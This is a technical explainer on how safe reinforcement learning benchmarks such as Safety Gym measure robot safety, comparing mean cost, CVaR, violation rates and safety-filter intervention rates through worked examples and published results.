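# Safety Metrics in Continuous-Control Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks: What They Measure and Where They Mislead

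## What does it mean to call a continuous-control agent safe?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. In continuous control, the agent steers a physical system, usually a simulated robot, and its actions are quantities such as motor force or turning rate rather than choices from a short list. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to avoid doing things its designers have marked as dangerous.

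Most of this work uses simulated benchmarks, where "safe" has a narrow meaning. The simulator counts specified unsafe events, and researchers call an agent safe if some statistic of that count stays under a chosen limit. A claim of safety therefore depends on the choice of events, statistic and limit.

### A robot among hazards

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, an OpenAI suite on which several later suites build. It includes a small robot called Point that moves on a flat floor. One actuator turns the robot and another drives it forwards or backwards, and at every time step the agent sets each actuator to a number between −1 and 1. When the robot reaches a goal area on the floor, a new goal appears elsewhere. The floor also has circular hazards, which are markings that the robot can drive straight across.

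The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action from what it observes. Here the policy is a neural network, and the agent observes the robot's own motion and simulated lidar readings of the objects around it. An episode is one run of the task and always lasts 1,000 steps here. Safety Gym changes the floor layout before each episode so that the agent cannot memorise a route. The return is the total reward of an episode, which the robot earns by moving towards goals and reaching them.

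Cost is a separate number, equal to 1 on each step that the robot spends inside a hazard and 0 on every other step. The episode cost is the sum of these values, so in this example it is the number of steps spent in hazards. Five crossings of five steps each give a cost of 25, and so does a single stop of 25 steps in the middle of one hazard.

The budget, written d, is the limit on episode cost. Ray and colleagues set it at 25, which lets the robot spend 2.5% of its time in places it is supposed to avoid. Safety Gym supplies the costs but not the limit. The human designer chooses the limit, and the algorithm determines what kind of limit it is.

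### The constrained problem

The standard formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward, and the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next. A CMDP adds one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. With r_t and c_t for the reward and cost at step t, and π for the policy, the problem that Ray and colleagues pose is

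$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big]\le d.$$

E is the average over all sources of randomness, including the floor layout and the policy's own random choices. The constraint rules out every policy whose average episode cost exceeds the budget, so a policy with an average cost of 26 is excluded however high its return. The optimal policy is the one with the highest average return among those that remain.

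Much of the theory discounts future costs. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) multiplies the cost at step t by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a step inside a hazard halfway through a 1,000-step episode weighs less than a hundredth of the same step at the start (0.99^500 ≈ 0.007), so an algorithm can keep the discounted sum low while the undiscounted count goes well over budget. Benchmarks often mix discounted and undiscounted costs. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark suite, defines its constraint on the discounted cost, but reports undiscounted episode costs as estimates of it and calls a policy safe when the undiscounted figure stays below 25.

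### Why cost stands apart from reward

A designer could drop the constraint and subtract a penalty from the reward for each step in a hazard. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can work out the right penalty from the safety requirement. Suppose a five-step shortcut through a hazard lets the robot reach one more goal, worth 1 point. Taking the shortcut raises the total reward if the penalty is 0.1 per step, but lowers it if the penalty is 0.3. Neither penalty translates into "25 steps per episode", because the number of steps in hazards depends on how often such shortcuts turn up and how well the robot drives, and the designer finds out that number only after training. If the penalty is too small, the agent will be unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Ray and colleagues also object that a fixed penalty may eventually produce a careful robot but does nothing to meet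 a requirement that the robot behave safely while it learns.

They also conjecture that separate costs transfer better between tasks. A rule against striking a human applies whatever the robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product gives little information about how to assemble another. They don't test this experimentally, but recommend it as a subject for research.

They argue for a limit, rather than a second quantity to minimize indefinitely, because safety requirements generally have what they call a saturation point. At that level the system satisfies the requirement, and reducing the quantity further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. The budget marks this level. Multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trades several aims off against one another, has no standard equivalent.

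The argument suits some dangers better than others. A motor can run slightly warm for a minute without a problem, but a robot arm striking a person is a problem the first time, so the saturation point for that danger is zero. The Safety Gym experiments do not establish that the Point robot's hazards saturate at 25 steps. Ray and colleagues describe that threshold as a hyperparameter, which a human selects. They also depart from the saturation idea when they rank two agents that both stay within budget, treating lower cost over the whole of training as an improvement because fewer unsafe things happened.

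Critics of the constrained approach say that it only moves the difficulty from the reward function to the cost function, since a badly written version of either can produce an unsafe agent. Ray and colleagues answer that techniques for learning reward functions from human data can also learn cost functions. That is a fair reply about method, but safety still depends on getting the cost function right. In the easier constrained version of the Goal task, for example, hitting a fragile vase adds nothing to the robot's cost, so an agent with an episode cost of zero could break the vase every time.

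### Four kinds of limit

The CMDP objective above bounds an average, so it permits any single episode, however bad, if enough good ones offset it. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common formulations, and others exist. Three alternatives to the average come up most often in discussions of benchmark scores.

A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode's cost C exceeds the budget d, written P(C > d) ≤ p. With p = 0.05, at most one episode in twenty may exceed the budget, but it may do so by any amount. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) note this limitation in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* and consider chance constraints particularly useful where there is a well-defined failure state, such as a collision with an obstacle.

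A limit on tail cost addresses this gap by averaging only the worst episodes. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR). CVaR at 10% is the mean episode cost of the worst tenth of episodes. Limiting it to 25 still permits an occasional high-cost episode, but only if the other episodes in the worst tenth have costs low enough to keep the mean of that tenth at or below 25.

The remaining kind applies at every state the agent visits. The Point robot, for example, must never be inside a hazard at any step of any episode. Where cost is graded, as with speed, the agent must never exceed the permitted value, but it can drive just under the speed limit indefinitely.

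Three invented policies for the Point robot show how the verdicts diverge.

| Episode costs of the policy | Mean at most 25 | At most 5% of episodes above 25 | CVaR at 10% at most 25 | No step in a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 in every episode | yes (25) | yes (0%) | yes (25) | no |
| 0 in 90% of episodes, 250 in 10% | yes (25) | no (10%) | no (250) | no |
| 0 in 96% of episodes, 1,000 in 4% | no (40) | yes (4%) | no (400) | no |

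The last row shows that the chance constraint can accept a policy that the limit on average cost rejects, so it is not always stricter than the average, although people commonly describe the alternatives that way. CVaR with the same limit is stricter, because the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes is never lower than the average cost of all episodes.

A limit on average cost can also limit the probability of entering a hazard, but only if the budget is very small. Wachi and colleagues use the standard inequality that the probability of the robot entering a hazard at all is no greater than the expected number of steps it spends in one. To guarantee with this inequality that at most 5% of episodes touch a hazard, a designer would have to set the budget at 0.05 steps. A budget of 25 steps gives no useful bound, because no probability exceeds 1. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement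 Learning* (2026) builds a cost function on the same principle, with a cost of nearly 1 for each unsafe state and a small negative cost for each safe one. It notes that any policy within the cost limit also meets the probability limit, but that a policy can meet the probability limit and still exceed the cost limit.

Most benchmarks use the average partly because it is mathematically convenient. As Wachi and colleagues explain, expected cost has the same structure as expected return, so existing methods for one also work for the other. Formulations that require safety with probability one usually lead to more safety but less reward.

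### The benchmark suites

Safety Gym combines three robots (Point, a wheeled Car and a four-legged Doggo) with three tasks, and 18 of its environments have constraints. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended Safety Gym after a software component it relied on was no longer supported. It added robots, speed limits, camera-based tasks and multi-agent tasks, along with SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms. Bullet-Safety-Gym (Gronauer, 2022) is another suite for safe navigation with three-dimensional physics.

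*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) presents a suite that comes from control engineering. Its systems are a pole balanced on a cart and a quadrotor drone confined to one or two dimensions, and its constraints apply at every control step rather than to a total. The suite can also disturb the sensors, the motors and the physical properties of the robot. CRAX offers eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. It runs both simulation and training on graphics processors, and reports that this makes training up to 200 times faster than on comparable suites.

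### The families of algorithms

Lagrangian methods turn the constraint back into a penalty, but adjust its weight, λ, during training. They maximise the return minus λ times the amount by which cost exceeds the budget, raising λ when cost is over budget and lowering it when cost is under. Ray and colleagues added this scheme to two standard algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), to obtain PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the policy may violate the constraint while λ is still adapting, so the method suits limits on expected cost but does not guarantee zero violations during learning.

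Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, tries to respect the budget at every update. It seeks the change in policy that promises the most reward, on two conditions: the predicted cost of the new policy must stay within budget, and the new policy must stay close to the old one, inside what they call a trust region. The prediction relies on data from the old policy, so it can be wrong, and they prove a bound on how wrong:

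$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here J_C is the discounted expected cost, δ is the size of the trust region, and ε is the largest change in expected future cost that a single action from the new policy causes at any state. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times ε. The discounted cost of the Point robot cannot exceed 100, so the guarantee rules out some possible costs only if ε is below about 0.07. In practice, CPO failed to fully satisfy the constraint on nearly all of the Safety Gym tasks, which Ray and colleagues attribute to approximation errors. Lagrangian methods, for which nobody had proved such a bound, satisfied the constraint more or less reliably.

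State augmentation gives the policy an extra input, which is how much of the budget is left. In *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), the Point robot would start with a budget of 25 and lose 1 for each step in a hazard, ignoring discounting. Once the budget fell below zero, a large penalty would replace the normal reward. The method aims to keep every episode within budget, not just the average. The paper gives the example of landing a plane, where a 0.99 probability of success may not be enough. Under mild conditions, a policy that looks only at the current state can be optimal for a limit on the average, but the running total matters when the limit applies to every episode, because a robot that has used 24 of its 25 steps should drive differently from one that has used none. The per-episode guarantee holds exactly only with an infinite penalty, so a working implementation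 uses a large finite one as an approximation.

Safety filters correct a policy's actions without changing the policy itself. If the policy's command is to move at full speed towards a hazard, the filter predicts the result and changes the command as little as it can to keep the robot in a safe set of states. Most filters need a model of the robot to do this, so their protection depends on the model's accuracy. A variant called a safety layer instead learns the constraints from data beforehand. Yuan and colleagues tested a simulated quadrotor on a path that ran outside its permitted region. PPO with a safety layer broke the constraints less than a conventional controller with a faulty model, but it struggled to follow the path while staying fully within bounds.

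## How is the safety of a trained policy measured?

After training, a researcher usually freezes the policy, runs it through evaluation episodes and records the cost at every step. Several scores can summarise that record, and the choice of score often changes which of two policies appears safer. Researchers call more than one of these scores the "violation rate". All of them measure the finished policy, not its behaviour during training.

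### The scores and their units

Suppose the researcher runs N episodes. Episode i lasts T_i steps, c_{i,t} is the cost at its step t, and C_i is its episode cost. The symbol **1**[·] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Five scores follow directly from the recorded costs:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{mean episode cost} &= \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} C_i\\
\text{share of unsafe steps} &= \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\mathbf{1}[c_{i,t}>0]}{\sum_{i}T_i}\\
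\text{share of episodes with any violation} &= \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}[C_i>0]\\
\text{share of episodes over budget} &= \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}[C_i>d]\\
\text{largest violation} &= \max_{i}\,C_i
\end{aligned}
$$

The mean episode cost, measured in cost per episode, estimates the quantity that a CMDP usually limits. The largest violation has the same unit but comes from a single episode. The other three scores are percentages, one of steps and two of episodes.

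"Largest violation" can also mean the deepest single breach, such as the most a robot exceeded its speed limit. A cost of 0 or 1 does not record depth, so measuring it requires a graded value. Control engineers often use a barrier function, h, which is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. For a speed limit, h can be the limit minus the current speed. If the lowest value of h in an episode is −2, the robot went over the limit by as much as 2 metres per second.

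The sixth score applies only to a policy with a safety filter. If the policy proposes one action and the robot executes another, the filter has intervened:

$$
\text{intervention rate} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\mathbf{1}\big[\lVert a^{\text{executed}}_{i,t}-a^{\text{proposed}}_{i,t}\rVert>\varepsilon\big]}{\sum_{i}T_i}
$$

This metric is the share of steps with an intervention, so a slight nudge to the steering and a full reversal of the motors each count as one intervention. The small tolerance ε keeps rounding errors from being counted as interventions.

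When all episodes have the same length and each step costs 0 or 1, mean episode cost equals the share of unsafe steps multiplied by the episode length. This no longer holds when unsafe steps can have costs other than 1. For example, in a task where only collisions incur a cost, raising that cost from 1 to 10 multiplies the mean episode cost by ten but doesn't change the share of unsafe steps.

It also fails when episodes differ in length. Suppose one episode has 1,000 steps, all safe, and another ends after 10 steps, 5 of them unsafe. The formula above pools all the steps and gives 5 out of 1,010, or about 0.5%. Averaging the unsafe share of each episode gives 25%. Both are reasonable measures of how often steps were unsafe, so a paper needs to specify which average it uses.

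### Policies A, B and C

In this example, three policies each run for 100 evaluation episodes of 1,000 steps. Each step has a cost of 0 or 1, and the cost budget is 25. Policy A has a cost of 20 in every episode. Policy B has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 150 in the other 10. Policy C has a cost of 0 in 50 episodes and 30 in the other 50.

| Score | A | B | C | Order, safest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
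| Mean episode cost | 20 | 15 | 15 | B and C, then A |
| Share of unsafe steps | 2% | 1.5% | 1.5% | B and C, then A |
| Episodes with any violation | 100% | 10% | 50% | B, C, A |
| Episodes over budget | 0% | 10% | 50% | A, B, C |
| Largest episode cost | 20 | 150 | 30 | A, C, B |

All three policies have a mean cost below 25, so all of them would count as safe in a benchmark that checks only the average. Their ranking depends on the score used. Policy A ranks last in the first three rows and first in the other two. Someone could therefore truthfully promote A by reporting that it never exceeds the budget, or B by reporting its lower mean cost and nine clean episodes out of ten.

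The right score depends on how unsafe behaviour causes harm. Mean episode cost and the share of unsafe steps measure how much unsafe behaviour to expect in the long run, so they suit harm that builds up steadily. If the hazards are patches of gravel that wear down the tyres, 1,000 episodes will include about 20,000 expected steps on gravel under A and 15,000 under either B or C. B does all its driving on gravel in a few bad episodes, but it wears the tyres as much as C does.

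If the hazard is a pond, the first step into it ruins the robot, so the share of episodes with any violation estimates the chance of ruining the robot in the next episode. Policy A is the worst choice because it drives into the pond in every episode, and policy B is the best. B's other 149 steps in the pond do no further harm, but they account for nearly all of its mean cost.

Some systems tolerate exposure to a hazard up to a fixed limit. Suppose the hazards are hot surfaces, and the motor survives up to 25 steps of heat and cools completely between episodes. Policy A never damages the motor, B damages it in one episode out of ten, and C damages it in half of its episodes. The share of episodes that exceed the 25-step budget measures this risk, and a chance constraint limits this share.

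However, that score is very sensitive to the budget. Policy C exceeds the budget by only 5 steps, so raising it from 25 to 30 would cut C's share from 50% to 0%, while B would stay at 10%. Lowering the budget to 19 would raise A's share from 0% to 100%. The score is meaningful only if the budget corresponds to a real threshold, and the usual budget of 25 in Safety Gym may not.

The largest violation measures the worst outcome observed, which matters to anyone designing a bumper or a heat shield. It depends on a single episode, and it can only stay the same or rise as the researcher runs more episodes. CVaR at 10%, the average over the worst tenth of episodes, depends less on any single one, although for these three policies it gives the same values of 20, 150 and 30.

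### What "violation rate" counts

Two papers define "violation rate" differently. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, test a safety filter that predicts the robot's motion with a learned model. They define the violation rate as the fraction of steps on which the barrier value h is below zero. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*, train groups of agents to avoid obstacles and one another. Their violation rate is the fraction of episodes, out of 100 by default, that incur a positive constraint penalty at any point.

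Policy A has a violation rate of 2% under the first definition and 100% under the second. The rates are 1.5% and 10% for policy B, and 1.5% and 50% for policy C. If two papers used different definitions, a reader comparing their figures could think that one method was fifty times safer than the other when both behaved exactly like policy A.

Counting steps suits a filter that checks every action. In the continuous-time problems of Wang and colleagues, agents act at irregular intervals, so counting episodes avoids giving a very short step the same weight as a long one, as a share of steps would.

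The share of steps that are unsafe (the step rate) limits the share of episodes with a violation (the episode rate) but doesn't usually determine it. If every episode has T steps and a share p of all steps is unsafe, the episode rate is lowest, at p, when the unsafe steps fill whole episodes. It is highest, at the smaller of pT and 1, when they are spread across as many episodes as possible. For p = 1.5% and T = 1,000, the episode rate could be anywhere from 1.5% to 100%, so the step rate puts almost no limit on it. The exception is a step rate of zero, which means that no episode had a violation.

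Sometimes a paper doesn't state the unit of its violation rate. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports an "average rate of constraint violation" on Safety Gym tasks modified so that an episode ends at the first violation. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that ignores cost and one of the paper's comparison methods, has a rate of 0.908 with the four-legged Doggo robot. This must be a share of episodes, not steps. An episode can contain at most one unsafe step, so if 0.908 were a share of steps, the average episode would last about 1.1 steps, which is hardly long enough for the robot to earn its average return of 17.

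Ending an episode at the first violation also makes several of the scores the same. Under this rule, policies A, B and C would have mean episode costs of 1, 0.1 and 0.5, which equal their shares of episodes with any violation. None of the three could exceed a budget of 25.

Safety metrics can also disagree within a single table. Kushwaha and Biron report both cost and violation rate for two simulated running robots with a speed limit, Walker and HalfCheetah. For SAC and two constrained versions of it, the cost is exactly 1,000 times the violation rate, which is expected if episodes last 1,000 steps and each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost. HalfCheetah under SAC, for example, has a cost of 979 and a violation rate of 97.9%. With the new filter, HalfCheetah has a cost of 191 and a violation rate of 82.8%. This could be because episodes lasted about 230 steps, or because the barrier function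 used a stricter speed limit than the simulator's cost function, but the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

Cost and violation rate rank two agents differently on Walker. The filtered agent has a lower cost than the agent trained with a fixed penalty (66 against 131) but a much higher violation rate (37.0% against 13.1%).

Kushwaha and Biron's most striking safety result is that, on two tasks with a pole balanced on a cart, their filtered agent has a violation rate of zero over three training runs, while plain SAC breaks the limit on the cart's position in 23.0% and 35.0% of steps. Both agents have a mean cost of 9.6 on the first task, even though only SAC breaks the limit, so cost there cannot be a count of position violations. The stated limit is 0.2 metres either side of the centre, so a cart inside it is never more than 0.2 metres from the nearer edge. Yet the lowest reported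 barrier values are about 1.94 and 1.81, so the barrier must use another scale or a wider limit. If the limit was wider, the zero violation rate refers to an easier constraint than the stated one, and the comparison with SAC holds only if both rates use the same limit.

A score that combines task performance with safety can hide how safe a policy is. Besides their violation rate, Wang and colleagues plot a training score that adds the task cost to the safety penalty, following earlier work. In their particle tasks, each step of overlap with an obstacle adds a penalty of 10. An episode with a task cost of 40 and no collision therefore gets the same score as one with a task cost of 30 and one step of collision. The separate violation rate can distinguish these episodes.

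### Interventions and violations

When a policy runs with a safety filter, the violation count measures the safety of the policy and filter together. The intervention count measures how often the policy proposed an action that the filter's rule forbids. The intervention count matters most when someone wants to remove the filter later, or when the filter's corrections hurt task performance.

The term "intervention rate" has a similar problem to "violation rate". In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) compared three kinds of filter with hard safety guarantees. Action replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one. Action projection moves it to the nearest safe one. Action masking lets the policy choose only from safe actions. The paper defines the intervention rate for replacement and projection as the share of steps on which the filter altered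 the action.

That definition would not work for their version of masking, which maps the full range of actions into the safe range and so changes nearly every action the policy proposes. For masking, they instead divide the average volume of the set of safe actions during an episode by its volume when the system is at its resting point. As written, a high ratio means that the policy had plenty of freedom, whereas a high share of altered steps means that it had little. They plot all three methods together and conclude that replacement relied on the safety mechanism much less than the other two, but only replacement and projection were measured in the same way.

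In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor, none of the three kinds of filter allowed a violation, so violation rates could not distinguish them. The methods still differed in how often they intervened and how much reward they earned, and lower intervention rates often went with higher reward.

To guarantee safety, a filter of this kind must reject every unsafe action, but it may also reject safe ones. The intervention rate therefore includes false alarms, which can be very common, so not every intervention prevents an accident.

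For example, Zhang and colleagues attached two different filters to policies already trained with SAC. Each filter has a recovery policy that takes over when an action looks too risky. The older filter, Recovery RL, estimates an action's risk by assuming that the ordinary task policy will continue afterwards. During the initial training phase, that policy has not yet learned to avoid danger, so the filter rates many harmless situations as dangerous. The newer filter assumes that the recovery policy will continue, and is designed to block only actions that lead to a state from which no policy could avoid failure.

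On the simplest task, SAC without a filter violated the constraint in 4.3% of episodes. Both filters reduced that to zero over 500 test episodes, but Recovery RL corrected 41.7% of all steps, while the newer filter corrected 0.9%. Since the unfiltered policy rarely violated the constraint, most of Recovery RL's corrections cannot have prevented a violation.

The results for Doggo show what such caution can cost:

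| SAC policy on the Doggo task | Episodes with a violation | Steps corrected | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 90.8% | none | 17.0 |
| Recovery RL filter | 0% | 98.7% | 0.8 |
| Newer filter | 0.2% | 78.0% | 13.3 |

Recovery RL had the fewest violations, but it overruled the policy on almost every step and left it with almost no return. The newer filter allowed a violation in about one episode out of 500 and kept most of the return. But it corrected more than three quarters of the steps, so its good safety record is not evidence that the SAC policy had become safe to use alone.

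A policy can have a low violation rate because it has failed to learn the task. Kushwaha and Biron varied a parameter, η, that controls how quickly Walker may approach its speed limit, with lower values making the filter stricter. At η = 0.7, the filter overrode the policy on 85% of steps, and the violation rate was 6.7%. They call that rate misleadingly low because the average return had collapsed to about 26, against 2,607 at the default η = 0.9. The robot had not learned to run properly, so it seldom exceeded the speed limit. All the settings also looked safe early in training for the same reason.

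At η = 0.5, the filter intervened on only 6.2% of steps, but the violation rate was 84.5%, so a low intervention rate does not by itself show that a policy is safe. Kushwaha and Biron explain that the stricter rule required corrections that the motors could not deliver. In such cases, their filter can relax its rule so that it can still find an action. This allowance is called slack, and the filter used it on most steps. They ran each of these two settings only once, so the percentages could change with another seed, but the mechanism is clear enough. They recommend reporting the share of steps with slack separately because it shows when the filter has stopped enforcing its rule.

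In the cart-and-pole task with a moving target, the filter intervened on about 0.02% of steps and the reported violation rate was zero. Leaving aside the doubt about the position limit, these are the results to expect from a policy that has learned the constraint itself. Running the same policy again without the filter would test this directly.

Some designs make that check hard to interpret. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) builds the filter into the policy as a final layer and trains the network through it. The layer moves each proposed action to the closest one that still lets a backup policy reach a small region certified as safe. An evaluator who treats the layer as part of the policy will record no interventions, however much it alters the network's raw output. Treating it as a filter may produce a high count, because training gave the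 network no reason to produce safe actions on its own.

Yun and colleagues also set a stricter standard than any score in the table for policies A, B and C. They require safety at every step from every starting state in a specified set. They prove that their method meets this standard, provided the robot's dynamics are known and the backup policy can recover from all of those starting states. A violation rate of 0% over 100 episodes covers only the 100 starting states tested.

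## What does a mean cost hide?

Averaging cost over episodes hides how unsafe steps are distributed among them. Policies B and C in the example above both have a mean episode cost of 15, although all of B's unsafe driving occurs in a tenth of its episodes and C's is spread over half. Summing cost within each episode hides the timing of unsafe steps, because 20 in a row and 20 scattered ones give the same total. If every unsafe step has a cost of 1, the total also hides how dangerous each step was.

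### How cost is spread over episodes

CVaR at 10% is one case of a general measure. For any share α of episodes, the exact definition is

$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F_C^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

Here F_C⁻¹(u) is the cost that a share u of episodes do not exceed, so the formula averages the costs in the top share α of the distribution. To estimate it from N evaluation episodes, a researcher sorts the costs from the lowest, C₍₁₎, to the highest, C₍N₎, and averages the last αN of them:

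$$\widehat{\text{CVaR}}_{\alpha}=\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=N-\alpha N+1}^{N}C_{(i)}.$$

With α = 0.1 and 100 episodes, CVaR is the mean cost of the ten highest-cost episodes. Policy A (20) meets a limit of 25, but B (150) and C (30) exceed it. The result depends heavily on α. With α = 0.5, B and C both score 30, because B's fifty highest-cost episodes include forty with zero cost. Some papers use α for the share of episodes they leave out, so a CVaR labelled 0.9 in one paper can be the same quantity as one labelled 0.1 in another.

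Since costs are never negative, CVaR at 10% cannot exceed ten times the mean. A mean cost of 2.5 or less therefore guarantees a CVaR within a budget of 25. With a mean of 20, CVaR can be anywhere from 20 to 200.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured where standard algorithms fall in that range. They tested CPO, FOCOPS and three Lagrangian methods (built on PPO, TRPO and SAC) on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks with a budget of 25. FOCOPS, like CPO, limits expected cost while keeping each new policy close to the old one. Every trained policy ran for 100 episodes, each with a new layout, and always took its average action instead of sampling one. Only PointGoal1 has results for all five algorithms, and each row below averages one to four training runs.

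| Task | Algorithm | Runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
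| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe if its CVaR at 10% is within the budget. No row qualifies, and the tail costs range from 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. CPO on PointGoal1 is the clearest example of a mean hiding high tail costs. Its mean cost of 19 would pass the usual test, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139 and the rest about 6.

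CPO's row is also the only one that would pass the usual test. The other eight have mean costs of 47 or more, so their means already show that those policies were over budget, and the tail cost adds only how bad their bad episodes were. CPO's return was about a ninth of what the best methods earned. In a later comparison on a fourth navigation task, PointPush1, two more policies had mean costs within budget (20 and 8) but tail costs far outside it (204 and 76), and both had returns of about zero. None of these three policies performs its task well. A stronger candidate is a policy trained on a version of PointGoal1 with a single hazard, which had a return of 27.9 and kept 90 of its 100 episodes within budget, but had a tail cost of 40.9. Tetteh and Fleming do not give its mean cost, but it would exceed 25 only if the 90 episodes within budget averaged more than 23.

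Tetteh and Fleming then tried four ways of tightening the constraint on PointGoal1, and repeated two of them on PointButton1. First, they trained a network to predict whether the robot could still avoid a violation, and let the policy pursue reward only in states where the network predicted that it could. Second, they gave the policy its remaining cost budget as an input, as in Sauté RL. Third, they set the Lagrangian weight from the worst costs among recent episodes. Fourth, they trained a network to predict the whole distribution of future costs for each action, so that they could apply the penalty to the actions with the worst tails. Every approach failed, with return falling towards zero while the tail cost on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130.

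A robot can accumulate a large cost while earning no reward. When Tetteh and Fleming plotted cost over time for 40 episodes of one policy per task, the highest-cost navigation episodes accumulated cost over long stretches, which would be consistent with a robot stuck among hazards.

The results were very different on locomotion tasks, where a robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit. OQ-SAC, a controller that Tetteh and Fleming adapted from earlier work, penalises the predicted tail cost and explores actions that look promising but uncertain. It was tail-safe in every training run with the HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper robots, and in four of five runs with Walker2d; the other run had a tail cost of 28.3. On HalfCheetah its tail cost was 0, while SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 308 and a tail cost of 597.

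Agents could be tail-safe without a penalty on the tail. A version of OQ-SAC that penalised only the mean was also tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah and Hopper. SAC-Lagrangian became tail-safe when Tetteh and Fleming trained it towards a mean of 10 on HalfCheetah, or 5 on Hopper, though with only one seed. A tail penalty was also not always sufficient. WCSAC, a version of SAC that penalises an estimate of the tail, had an average tail cost of 180 on Hopper.

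Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a method can control the tail when its policy reliably produces episodes that are both safe and rewarding. OQ-SAC stayed within budget in all 200 episodes on HalfCheetah and in 99.5% of 200 on Walker2d, with high returns on both. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes earned almost nothing. On PointButton1, some safe episodes earned a lot, but they made up only 7% of the total. This may be because the hazards in navigation tasks lie where the robot needs to go, so a penalty that discourages danger also discourages the task.

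The explanation fits the data but comes close to restating them, since a policy that is nearly always safe and rewarding has a controlled tail almost by definition. Tetteh and Fleming present it only as an association. Every task with a controlled tail was a locomotion task and every task without one was a navigation task, so any other difference between the two groups could be the cause. They tried to separate the explanation from those other differences by varying the number of hazards, but they used a single seed and found no safe setting. They also chose OQ-SAC's penalty weight separately for each task and estimated each tail from only ten episodes.

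### How cost is grouped in time

Two 1,000-step episodes can each have a cost of 20 with different patterns of violation. The robot might stay in one hazard for 20 consecutive steps in the first episode and enter 20 hazards for one step each in the second. CVaR cannot distinguish these episodes because it is calculated from episode totals.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), which they apply to behaviour during training. Training alternates between collecting a batch of episodes, called a rollout, and updating the policy. If m_τ is the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in episode τ, and l_τ is the length of that episode, then the score of a rollout D and its average over rollouts are

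$$\text{MCC}_D=\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{m_\tau}{l_\tau},\qquad \text{EMCC}=\mathbb{E}_D\big[\text{MCC}_D\big].$$

The two episodes above have ratios of 0.02 and 0.001. Eckel and colleagues compute EMCC separately for each third of training because they expect the most exploration at the start. They can also average only the highest scores in each third, as CVaR does.

They give two reasons for caring about long violations. They argue that a long violation does more harm than a few brief ones, and that brief violations tend to happen at the edge of the unsafe region, where the agent learns most about where the boundary is.

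Their test environment, Circle2D, rewards an agent for approaching the centre of a circular region that it must not enter. Episodes last at most 50 steps and the budget is 5. The best safe policy enters a narrow corridor cut into the far side of the circle. These are some of the results at the hardest level, averaged over three seeds:

| Circle2D, level 3 | CPO | WCSAC | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
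| EMCC, first third of training | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| EMCC, middle third | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| EMCC, last third | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Cost per step over all of training | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Mean episode cost after training | 8.28 | 0.01 | 9.00 |

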